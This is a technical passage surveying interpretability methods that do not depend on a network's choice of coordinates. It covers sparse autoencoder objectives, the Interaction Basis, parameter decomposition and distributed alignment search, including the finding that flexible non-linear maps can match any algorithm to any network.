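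Braun and colleagues observed this kind of freedom in practice. Purely end-to-end autoencoders learned quite different features from different random seeds, while the standard version and the version with later-layer errors each learned similar features across seeds. Before layer 10, the purely end-to-end reconstructions averaged only 15% of the original length, excluding the first token, compared with 91% for the standard autoencoder. LayerNorm rescales the stream before each layer uses it, so a short reconstruction can still produce nearly the right output with a lower sparsity penalty. Including later-layer errors thus makes the features reproducible, but it also makes them depend on the geometry of later hidden states. In a residual stream this is a minor drawback, since rotations leave these errors unchanged.

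Squared error may be good enough when it tracks the effect on the network's outputs, but it does not always do so. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a clean power law between the two when only the size of the autoencoder varies, but the relation broke down in some cases when $k$ changed after training. The power law also describes autoencoders trained in one coordinate system, and a different objective can do much better. In Braun and colleagues' comparison, end-to-end autoencoders raised the network's loss by less than 45% as much as standard ones with equally many active features.

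### Later variants

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, shortens training by using squared error first and adding the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the network's loss with reconstructions and its original loss. It usually matched full end-to-end training in about half the time, but did worse at $k=20$. Results on SAEBench were mixed. For ReLU autoencoders, sparse probing improved but the removal of misleading correlations got worse.

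Karvonen keeps the squared error throughout, so stretching the activations along one direction still changes the result. He multiplies the KL divergence by the ratio of the two losses, recomputed for every batch. Multiplying all activations by the same number then scales both terms equally, so their balance doesn't depend on units, whereas with a fixed weight it would. His sparsity penalty changes even when the activations are only rotated. As printed, it weights each feature by the sum of the absolute entries of its dictionary column. That sum is 1 for $(1,0)$ and $\sqrt2$ for the same vector rotated by 45 degrees, so the penalty favours features along single neurons.

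He also found that a rank-2 correction to an autoencoder trained on squared error gave more than half the benefit of fine-tuning, so much of the damage from training on squared error seems to have a simple, easily corrected source.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) scores its autoencoder by how well it predicts the tokens of a reasoning step, so its reconstruction loss contains no distance between hidden states. It also adds noise of a fixed size to every entry of the code. This noise could replace the rule about column lengths, because a code that shrinks too far becomes hard to distinguish from the noise.

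Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, describe an inner product that would keep a squared error but take its weights from the network. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the hidden state, and let $\pi$ be the vector of output probabilities. They define

$$G(h)=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top\big)J.$$

For a small reconstruction error $e$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12e^\top Ge$. A change of coordinates turns $e$ into $De$ and $J$ into $JD^{-1}$, so $e^\top Ge$ stays the same. Zaher and colleagues use $G$ to motivate their work but leave training with it to future research. $G$ varies between hidden states, and any error with no first-order effect on the output probabilities has length zero under it. A dictionary fitted with this measure alone would therefore be as undetermined in those directions as the single element $w$ in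 the example.

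## Building a canonical basis from the network's own computation

An inner product derived from the network's outputs, like the one Zaher and colleagues define, fixes lengths and angles but leaves the axes free to rotate. Two inner products on the same space usually fix the axes too, because only one set of directions is orthogonal under both. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use this fact to build the Interaction Basis. One inner product reflects how the hidden states vary, and the other reflects how strongly the outputs respond to them. They aim to satisfy coordinate freedom by converting any linear description of a layer into the same canonical coordinates.

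### Three sources of redundancy

Bushnaq and colleagues observe that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function on the training data, including settings that no symmetry of the architecture connects. Singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models with redundant parameters, predicts that training favours weights that can vary in many ways without changing this function, because they occupy a larger region of low loss. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that redundant parameters obscure the computation, so a description that doesn't depend on them should be easier to interpret. They identify three sources of redundancy.

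A layer's activations can be linearly dependent. For example, if two neurons have equal activations on every input, like the duplicate ReLU neurons described earlier, shifting outgoing weight from one to the other doesn't change the inputs to the next layer. Each such dependence adds one degree of freedom to the incoming weights of every neuron in the next layer.

The gradients that reach a layer can also be linearly dependent. For example, if the outputs depend on two neurons only through their sum, adding a small amount to the first neuron's input and subtracting it from the second's can leave the outputs unchanged. In general this works only for small changes, because gradients don't describe the effects of large ones.

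Finally, several ReLUs can be active on the same inputs. On the data they then act as a linear layer, and one can mix them with any invertible matrix with nonnegative entries. The earlier matrix $D$, which adds the second coordinate to the first, failed to pass through a ReLU at $(1,-1)$. If the two neurons' inputs always have the same sign, that case never occurs and $D$ passes through.

The Interaction Basis removes the redundancy caused by dependent activations and dependent gradients, but it has no step that uses synchronized ReLUs to simplify its description of the network. Mixing these ReLUs is a linear change of the layer's hidden states, so it doesn't alter the features the method finds.

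### From hidden states to features

For a layer with hidden state $h(x)$ on input $x$, and outputs $y_k$, the method computes two matrices by averaging over $n$ inputs:

$$G=\frac1n\sum_x h(x)h(x)^\top,\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_x\sum_k \nabla y_k(x)\,\nabla y_k(x)^\top.$$

The gradients are with respect to $h$. $G$ records which directions the states use, and $M$ records which directions affect the outputs.

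The method first whitens the states. It factors $G$ as $U^\top EU$, where the rows of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $E$ is diagonal, and drops every direction whose entry in $E$ is zero, since no state has a component along it. The second-moment matrix of the whitened states $\tilde h=E^{-1/2}Uh$ is the identity.

It then expresses $M$ in the whitened coordinates and diagonalizes it:

$$\tilde M=E^{1/2}UMU^\top E^{1/2}=V^\top\Lambda V.$$

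Rotating by $V$ keeps the states white, so both matrices are now diagonal. The method drops the directions with a zero in $\Lambda$, which have no first-order effect on any output, and scales the rest by their importance. The features are

$$\hat h=\Lambda^{1/2}VE^{-1/2}Uh.$$

The exponents here follow Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, because the original paper prints them inconsistently.

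The derivation approximates the second derivatives of a loss that measures how much new weights change the outputs. It assumes that activations are independent of gradients and that different layers are independent of each other. Bushnaq and colleagues call these assumptions strong, but the invariance of the result doesn't rely on them.

### Why the features don't depend on the coordinates

Suppose $h'=Dh$ for an invertible $D$, and for simplicity that $G$ is invertible. Gradients transform like readouts, so

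$$G'=DGD^\top,\qquad M'=D^{-\top}MD^{-1}.$$

The whitened states from the two descriptions are linearly related, $\tilde h'=Q\tilde h$. Both have the identity as their second-moment matrix, so $QQ^\top=I$ and $Q$ is orthogonal. The gradients in whitened coordinates then change by $Q$ as well, which gives $\tilde M'=Q\tilde MQ^\top$. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as $\tilde M$, and if $v$ is an eigenvector of $\tilde M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $Qv$ is the matching eigenvector of $\tilde M'$. The feature's value on any input is

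$$\sqrt\lambda\,(Qv)^\top\tilde h'=\sqrt\lambda\,v^\top Q^\top Q\tilde h=\sqrt\lambda\,v^\top\tilde h,$$

which is the value from the original description. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so each feature may flip. Sorting by eigenvalue fixes the order. If several eigenvalues are equal, their features can rotate among themselves.

For example, let two uncorrelated neurons have mean squares 4 and 1, and let the network's outputs be $h_1$ and $3h_2$. Then $G=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, $M=\mathrm{diag}(1,9)$ and $\tilde M=\mathrm{diag}(4,9)$. The features are $3h_2$, with eigenvalue 9, and $h_1$, with eigenvalue 4. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses $G$ alone, would rank the first neuron higher. With the usual $D$,

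$$G'=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M'=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad G'M'=\begin{pmatrix}4&5\\0&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product $GM$ always has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $\tilde M$, here 4 and 9 again. Its eigenvectors, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, are the features' directions, and $D^{-1}$ maps them back to the two original axes. By contrast, the first principal component of the rewritten states maps back to about $(0.76,0.24)$, a mixture of both neurons. If $h_1$ were the only output, $M$ would be $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and the method would drop the second neuron, no matter how much it varied.

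The eigenvalues also define an approximate rank that doesn't depend on the layer's coordinates, unlike one based on the Jacobian's singular values. A feature with a tiny eigenvalue has little influence whichever linear coordinates are used. The approximate rank still depends on the dataset and on the units of the outputs.

One can also obtain the features from a table of the dot products between every gradient $\nabla y_k(x)$ and every state $h(z)$, where $x$ and $z$ range over all inputs. A change of coordinates does not change these dot products, and the features are the table's singular vectors, scaled by its singular values. In a linear network without biases, the gradients are the same for every input, so each dot product equals the output $y_k(z)$. Every layer then has the same features, the principal directions of the outputs, so the basis can distinguish layers in real networks only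 because those networks are nonlinear. The linear case agrees with the earlier theorem that polynomial invariants of a linear network's hidden layers contain nothing beyond its input-output behaviour.

### Looking only to the next layer

The Local Interaction Basis replaces the outputs in $M$ with the features of the next layer. The computation starts with the final layer's principal components, which are not rescaled, and works backwards. The invariance follows by induction, because the next layer's features are already the same in every linear description, and sign flips or rotations among them don't change $M$. The method also subtracts the mean state, so shifts have no effect.

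Using the next layer reduces the compute needed for the gradients. It is also meant to make interactions sparse, so that each feature affects few features in the next layer. For linear layers, it connects each feature to exactly one feature in the next layer. For nonlinear layers, Bushnaq and colleagues guess that it makes interactions sparse but have not proven it. On one modular addition model, the local and global versions needed almost the same number of interactions, with 133 and 131 across the attention layer and 82 each across the feed-forward layer.

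The method measures how strongly feature $j$ affects feature $i$ in the next layer using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, taking the root mean square over the data. A hidden neuron's share of an attribution normally depends on an arbitrary choice of linear coordinates, but here the canonical basis fixes the coordinates before the attributions are computed. The method then deletes the weakest interactions, recomputing each next-layer feature without its deleted inputs, until performance falls below a threshold. A basis counts as sparser if fewer interactions remain.

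### Tests against principal components

The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks usually solve this task with waves of a few frequencies, so a researcher can check whether each feature follows a single frequency.

The new basis was better at leaving out directions with no later effect. Among the first 25 features between the attention and feed-forward layers, Bushnaq and colleagues counted 3 apparently irrelevant ones across the five models, compared with 14 for PCA. The new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the feed-forward layer in only three. Its features were no more likely than PCA's to follow a single frequency. PCA had at least as many such features among the leading ones in four models, and the fifth was an outlier. A clustering algorithm mostly separated the frequencies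 into modules in one model, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, but did not do so reliably in the others.

The results were clearer for five small networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. Each had two hidden layers of 60 neurons, and their test accuracies ranged from 46.6% to 48.4%. The new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA in every layer of every network. In one network, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of its original value.

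The new basis also concentrated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several. In the final layer, this direction ranked a random pair of one animal and one vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the whole model. Setting the feature to its average for the image's true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This confirms that the network uses the feature, though the gain is unsurprising because the intervention gives the network the correct category.

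The advantage nearly disappeared on language models. In GPT-2 Small, both bases allowed 80% to 95% of interactions to be deleted before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis was somewhat sparser in most feed-forward layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. In the middle of the network, the new basis's first four features tracked a token's position, which explained about 97% of their variance. Most other features had no clear meaning, and PCA gave similar results. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, the new basis was sparser in every attention and feed-forward layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found no evidence of modules in either language model.

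### What the weak result shows

A basis can have no more features than the layer has dimensions, so it cannot include every feature if the layer uses superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed on language models because it assumes that features form a basis. They found the features from sparse autoencoders, which allow for superposition, easier to interpret.

The experiment can't isolate this cause, because the method could fail even with few features. The method uses only averages of squares and products, which contain no information about whether features are rarely active. Suppose the outputs in the two-neuron example are $h_1$ and $2h_2$, so that both eigenvalues are 4. Even if each neuron is active only for one topic, the method can't distinguish the neurons from any rotated pair of whitened directions. If the eigenvalues are close but not equal, the axes are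 sensitive to sampling error. The method also requires the features to be uncorrelated, but the topics of real text are correlated.

The amount of data may also have mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated the gradient matrix from 500 sequences for GPT-2 Small and from 50,000 for TinyStories-1M, where the advantage over PCA was more consistent. But they doubt that more data would make the GPT-2 features useful.

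The result is therefore evidence against this rule for choosing axes, but it leaves open whether coordinate freedom is a useful requirement. It shows that meeting the requirement isn't enough to make features interpretable. PCA doesn't meet the requirement for general linear maps, yet it did about as well on GPT-2. That model's architecture already rules out uneven stretching in the residual stream, so the extra invariance corrects less there.

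### Removing the freedom during training

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier, by training transformers that can't rely on arbitrary coordinates. Each transformer receives labelled points, for example 64 points with 7 features and 3 classes, and classifies one more. Reordering the features or renaming the classes shouldn't change how it solves this task.

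At every layer, they shuffle the feature coordinates and the label coordinates separately, apply attention, and undo the shuffle:

$$Z_{\ell+1}=Z_\ell+\mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)P_\ell^\top.$$

The rows of $Z_\ell$ are the tokens' states, and $P_\ell$ is the permutation. If the permutation were fixed, the layer's weights could absorb it and it would have no effect. Lutz and colleagues draw a new permutation for every forward pass, so a single set of weights has to work in all the resulting coordinate systems.

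The trained weights became far more regular. Each layer's query-key and value-output products were close to matrices with just two free numbers, one for features and one for labels. Inserting such matrices into the attention formula gives an explicit algorithm. For the labelled points, with features $X$ and labels $Y$ centred across classes in each product, one layer computes

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha XX^\top+\gamma YY^\top),\quad X\leftarrow X+\alpha'AX,\quad Y\leftarrow Y+\gamma'AY.$$

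Points attend to others with similar features and the same label, and these attention weights update both features and labels. The point to be classified attends to the labelled points in the same way.

Lutz and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers use the same algorithm in a less readable form. After averaging over five training runs, the two kinds of model gave nearly the same probabilities for the correct class, with an $R^2$ above 0.98. The gradients of their outputs with respect to the test point had a rank correlation above 0.95. The simplified algorithm matched the ordinary transformer's outputs with an $R^2$ of about 0.9.

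These comparisons show that the models compute similar functions, but not that they compute them in the same way, because gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function. The constrained model is readable, but finding out whether the ordinary one performs the same steps in other coordinates would require comparing their hidden states.

The method also requires a researcher to know the task's symmetries in advance. Lutz and colleagues study synthetic tasks, use single-head attention without feed-forward layers or normalization, and randomize only permutations.

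### Decomposing the weights

Several of the researchers behind the Interaction Basis later studied weights instead of hidden states. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's parameters into components that sum to the original. Each input should need only a few components, and each component should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank.

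This limits the method to one set of weights, since other weights can produce the same behaviour. A valid decomposition still carries over to new coordinates. If $W=\sum_cW_c$ and an invertible matrix $D$ transforms the input states, then $WD^{-1}=\sum_cW_cD^{-1}$, and every component keeps its rank and its effect on the outputs.

Training may still find a different decomposition after a change of basis, because the method penalizes a sum of powers of the singular values instead of rank, and only orthogonal changes preserve that sum. For example, dividing a hidden coordinate by 10 means multiplying the weights applied to it by 10 to keep the network's output the same. Components that use those weights then get a larger penalty, even though their effect is no larger.

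Braun and colleagues would like their method to be invariant to every change of parameters that preserves the underlying algorithm, but they concede that it isn't when a change mixes layers. A computation spread over several layers can have a higher total rank than the same computation in one layer, so the method favours the single-layer version. They speculate that a quantity from singular learning theory could replace rank.

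*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach cheaper by using low-rank pieces, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_cv_c^\top.$$

Here $v_c$ is a readout of the incoming state and $u_c$ is a displacement of the outgoing one, so they change in opposite ways under a change of basis, and neither has to be converted into the other. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, which removes the restriction that Bushnaq and colleagues blamed for the earlier failure. They compare the method to a singular value decomposition that accounts for later effects, and the Interaction Basis does something similar for linear networks.

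For each token, a separate network estimates how important each piece is. Pieces with zero importance must be removable, fully or partly and in any combination, with little effect on the output. To enforce this, training searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most. The resulting pieces were about as interpretable as the features of transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate a layer. In attention layers, the pieces usually spanned several heads. But this decomposition comes from an optimization, so the uniqueness proof for the Interaction Basis doesn't apply to it.

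Bushnaq and colleagues also say that working with parameters avoids the need to choose a baseline activation. In a network with biases, the choice is only hidden. Shifting every incoming state by $t$ and changing the bias from $b$ to $b-Wt$ preserves the layer's output. Removing the piece $W_c=u_cv_c^\top$ now gives

$$(W-W_c)(h+t)+b-Wt=(W-W_c)h+b-W_ct,$$

which differs by $W_ct$ from the result before the shift. Whether a piece seems unnecessary can therefore depend on where the origin lies, as it does when one sets an activation to zero.

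## Matching a network to an algorithm through a learned change of coordinates

Most of the methods so far look for features first and leave the researcher to work out what the network does with them. A researcher can also start with an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and search for coordinates in which the network carries it out. The change of coordinates is then part of the result, so the researcher has to decide how complicated a change to allow.

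### Intervening on an algorithm and on a network

Consider a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is given by

$$(x_1==x_2)==(x_3==x_4).$$

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes $A=(x_1==x_2)$ and $B=(x_3==x_4)$, then compares $A$ with $B$. Another stores only $A$ and computes the rest in the last step. A third stores only $x_1$. All three always give the same answers, so we can't tell from a network's outputs which of them it uses, if any.

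Changing a stored variable can make the algorithms give different answers. An interchange intervention runs an algorithm on a base input but gives one variable the value it has for a source input. Let the base input be $(a,b,c,c)$ and the source input $(d,d,e,f)$, where different letters are different objects. The correct answer is false for both inputs. Intervening on $A$ changes it from false to true. $B$ is already true, so the answer becomes true. In the algorithm that stores $x_1$, intervening on $x_1$ replaces $a$ with $d$, which still differs from $b$, so the answer stays false.

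To do the same in a network, a researcher picks a part of the hidden state to stand for the variable and patches that part from the source run into the base run. If the network and the algorithm respond the same way to every such intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the general theory. The match is rarely perfect, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50% on a task with two equally common answers.

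### Learning the coordinates

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-neuron network to show that whether a network is judged to match an algorithm can depend on the coordinates. The network receives two bits $p$ and $q$, rotates the vector $(p,q)$ by 20 degrees, and outputs true if the two neurons add up to more than 1.8, which happens only if both bits are 1. The input $(0,1)$ gives the hidden state $(-0.34,0.94)$, and $(1,1)$ gives $(0.60,1.28)$.

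Suppose the algorithm stores $p$ and $q$ and then checks that both are 1. If we run it on $(0,1)$ but replace $p$ with its value from $(1,1)$, the answer should become true. Patching the network's first neuron in the same way gives $(0.60,0.94)$, which adds up to 1.54, so the network answers false. If we rotate the hidden states back by 20 degrees, their coordinates are $p$ and $q$. Patching the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives $(0.60,1.28)$, and the network answers true.

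Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix, and let $P$ keep the rotated coordinates assigned to a variable and set the others to zero. The patched state is

$$R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

Gradient descent adjusts $R$, with the network's weights fixed, until the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates per variable, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns the number.

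Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved the equality task perfectly. The table gives the accuracies with eight rotated coordinates per variable, from the best of three runs on the training data.

| Stored variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| First equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| First object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

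The network appears to compute both equalities by the first layer and to have largely merged them by the second. A search over groups of unrotated neurons reached only 60% in the first layer, so it would have missed this.

A variable can be mislabeled even when the match is 100% accurate. In a second task, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. In layer 9, DAS found coordinates that perfectly matched a variable for whether the first sentence's word entails the second's, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further rotation split these coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word. The coordinates apparently stored the two words, and later layers could work out the relation. In the equality network, the same test for the first object reached only 51% accuracy, which suggests this network stores the relation itself.

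The set of maps that DAS searches determines how much its results depend on coordinates. As with probes, each map $\phi$ has a counterpart $\phi\circ g^{-1}$ after a change of coordinates $g$, and the best possible accuracy stays the same if the search includes these counterparts. A search over orthogonal matrices includes them when $g$ is a rotation, but not when it is a stretch. A search over all invertible matrices also includes them for stretches, because it can choose a patch's readout and displacement separately. A search over all reversible maps includes them for every change of coordinates.

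Coordinate freedom thus seems to favour the widest search. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an exact match carries over to a model rewritten by a reversible map, but that such a match doesn't show where the model represents each variable.

### Why any algorithm can match any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task if a researcher may use any reversible map at each layer. The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they can take on some input, possibly after other such interventions.

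For example, we can use the coordinates described earlier in which every layer contains the input. Swapping $x_1$ in these coordinates produces exactly the hidden state the network would have if the first object were different. The network solves the task, so it gives the right answer from that state. The algorithm that stores $x_1$ therefore fits perfectly at any layer where different inputs have different hidden states, even if DAS scores 50% there.

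For the general proof, we number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider a layer with two coordinates, one for a variable and one spare. We choose a map that sends the hidden state for input $n$ to $(n,n)$. Each coordinate then identifies the input, so it determines the value of any variable the algorithm might store. Replacing the first coordinate of base input 2 with that of source input 5 gives $(5,2)$, which no input produces.

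Nothing so far determines which hidden state the inverse map sends $(5,2)$ to. The proof picks an unused hidden state from which the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer for this swap. Repeating this for every pair turns the map into a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only needs to have hidden states that lead to each answer. The spare coordinate preserves the information that later layers need, so the same construction works layer by layer.

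| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| One can number the inputs | Unused hidden states must outnumber the swaps | Text and digital images satisfy it |
| Different inputs have different hidden states at every layer | Each new coordinate must identify the input | Almost certain for language models, as discussed earlier, but ReLU layers can violate it |
| From every layer, some hidden state leads to each answer | Each swap needs a state that gives the right answer | Usually plausible, and no input has to produce that state, but a language model's readout can make some tokens impossible to predict |
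| The network has room for the variables in the right order, plus a spare neuron in each layer | Later variables depend on earlier ones | Weak for large networks, but it rules out algorithms with too many successive steps |
| The network solves the task | Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel and leave the network's own answer | Normally true of networks that people want to explain |

The maps in the proof can be discontinuous, which Wentworth's version of coordinate freedom doesn't allow. But smooth maps are enough for finitely many inputs, because the construction then specifies only where finitely many distinct points go.

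Requiring that every patched state be one that some input produces, in order to rule out the lookup table, would exclude untrained networks, since their own answers are wrong, but it wouldn't show which algorithm a trained network uses for the equality task. Suppose we sort the inputs into four classes by the values of $A$ and $B$, number the inputs within each class by $k$, and describe each hidden state by $(A,B,k)$. If the classes are equally large, swapping $A$ always gives the state of another real input, and a network that solves the task answers correctly. The algorithm that stores $x_1$ also passes, because its swaps correspond to real inputs too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up the related problem of interventions that produce unusual states.

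### What flexible maps find in practice

Gradient descent may fail to find a map that exists, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments comparing three kinds of map. With the identity map, they kept the neurons as they are and selected the best ones for each variable. The linear maps are orthogonal, as in DAS. The non-linear maps are reversible residual networks, which split a vector into two halves and repeatedly add a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function undoes each step, so the map is reversible however complicated the functions are.

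On the equality task, accuracy for the two equality algorithms was again much lower in the third layer with orthogonal maps. A researcher using these maps would conclude that the equalities become inaccessible as the computation proceeds. But with a ten-layer non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

Sutter and colleagues then used a randomly initialized network of the same kind. With the most flexible map, this untrained network matched the algorithm with both equalities in over 80% of interventions. The test used new random vectors as objects, so the map can't have reached this score by memorizing its training examples. Presumably the map itself learned to recognize equal objects from the hidden states and to write back a state that gives the required answer. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher accuracies.

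Orthogonal maps are much less able to do this, but they sometimes can. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS couldn't raise the accuracy above chance in small random networks. The accuracy did increase when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because DAS had many more random mechanisms to search through.

The algorithm that stores $x_1$ scored near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had lost the information, but found no two inputs with the same hidden state among 1.28 million, in any of ten repetitions. The non-linear map scored over 99% on its training set when that set had 1,000 interventions, but no more than 55% when it had 1.28 million. They conclude that a perfect map would be too complicated for their residual network to learn.

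Distances between hidden states suggest why the map that recovers $x_1$ is so complicated. Among the inputs, the closest pair with the same values of $A$ and $B$ was 0.085 apart on average over the repetitions, compared with 0.16 for the closest pair with different values. In the third layer, these distances were 0.00033 and 0.015. The network had moved inputs with the same values of $A$ and $B$ very close together, so the map has to magnify tiny differences to recover $x_1$. An analysis that uses a flexible map with limited capacity can therefore still reject an algorithm, but the rejection depends on the map's size and training as well as on the network.

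### Networks with a known algorithm

In another experiment, the correct algorithm was known in advance. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be true when the first, second and third pairs of objects match, respectively. The task is to compute $(A\wedge B)\vee(B\wedge C)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". One algorithm stores $A\wedge B$ and $B\wedge C$. The other stores $B$ and $A\vee C$ and combines them as $B\wedge(A\vee C)$, which always gives the same answer.

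Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first pair of variables in chosen neurons of its second layer. Under both the identity map and the orthogonal maps, the network matched the first algorithm perfectly at that layer but matched the second in only about 75% of interventions. A network trained on the second algorithm showed the reverse, matching the first in about 65% of interventions. With the non-linear map, these differences almost disappeared, and both algorithms appeared to fit both networks.

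This is clear evidence that flexible maps can fit an algorithm the network wasn't trained to use. It is weaker evidence that linear maps are right for other networks, because training placed this network's variables in separate neurons, where a linear search was bound to succeed.

### Language models before and after training

The language model experiments used the name task from the GPT-2 patching experiments on the Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The algorithm stores whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary in the earlier example) and uses this to choose between the two names.

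Only the two larger models learned the task. But with random weights, models of all four sizes matched the algorithm almost perfectly under a non-linear map. After training, the two smaller models matched it less well, perhaps because their hidden states had come to point in similar directions. A model that fails the task can still score highly because accuracy is measured on runs with a swap, where the map determines which hidden state the later layers receive.

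The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training, and so was a four-layer map except for a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached that accuracy only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close only by the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

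These tests used new sentences, but the names could come from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the non-linear map failed on the randomly initialized model. On the trained model, it still matched perfectly, and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that hadn't here. The same kind of test wouldn't have done so in the equality task, where the map succeeded on the random network even with objects that hadn't been used to train it.

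Failure to find a match can also have several causes. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other training seeds, one trained model solved the task but no map matched it to the algorithm. They suspect the map was poorly trained, since they did little tuning. In one run on a random model, the map's loss stayed flat for thousands of steps before dropping suddenly, so stopping early would have suggested that no match existed.

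### The earlier dispute about probes

Researchers had a similar argument about probes. A powerful probe may compute a property from raw information in the hidden state, even if the network never computes it. A linear probe may miss a property that the network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues describe several attempts to resolve this, none of which settled the matter:

- Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe could learn arbitrary labels, to find out how much of its accuracy came from memorization.
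- Pimentel and colleagues reported accuracy together with the probe's complexity.
- Voita and Titov measured how compactly a probe and its remaining errors could describe the labels.

A flexible reversible map can undermine causal abstraction, which was supposed to avoid the problem by testing whether changing the hidden state changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Such a map has even more freedom than a probe. It can decode the whole input from one part of the state, as a powerful probe can, and its inverse can then construct a state that produces the desired answer. An intervention shows that the new state controls the output, but the map may have done the computation that selected that state.

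A researcher who reports a causal abstraction therefore has to name the permitted maps, just as a measurement of usable information requires a named set of predictors. With a larger set of maps, a successful match reveals less about the network, and a failed match reveals more if the search was thorough. Even a small set may not single out one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues report that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

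### Is linearity a finding or an assumption?

Restricting the search to linear maps makes a match informative. The results above also suggest that networks tend to represent variables linearly, since otherwise we would not expect orthogonal maps to improve along with a model's performance, or to work on names outside their training set. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The known candidates came from smaller or more specialized networks. For instance, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences form layered "onion" representations that are clearly non-linear.

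The absence of examples is hard to interpret, however, because most researchers search only for linear representations, partly for convenience. Geiger and colleagues noted that their method would be well defined for non-linear maps that are invertible and differentiable, but harder to implement efficiently. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis after finding that the performance of orthogonal maps tracked that of the 410-million-parameter model, but say they can't justify this formally. In some cases the orthogonal maps scored higher on the task than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of it.

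Some of the disagreement is about the word "linear". Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a non-linear representation, while *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes the features as linear but irreducibly multi-dimensional. A single direction can't capture a circle, but a two-dimensional subspace can, and DAS can swap such a subspace. The example therefore challenges the assumption that features are one-dimensional more than it challenges DAS.

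*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how simple networks acquire linear representations during training. With one smooth activation function, the result approaches that of a purely linear network in a suitable limit, but with ReLU it is very different. Linear structure depends on the architecture and training conditions, so researchers can't assume every network has it.

The restriction also doesn't prevent all false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps find features that imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated parts of the network. In one test, the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The mechanism resembles the misleading patches Makelov and colleagues described, in which variation in a disconnected unit activated a dormant one. In tasks that needed more flexibility, rotations failed to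 find meaningful representations, but adding a general linear map to the rotation made false matches more likely. The paper still recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail and checking carefully for this kind of imitation.

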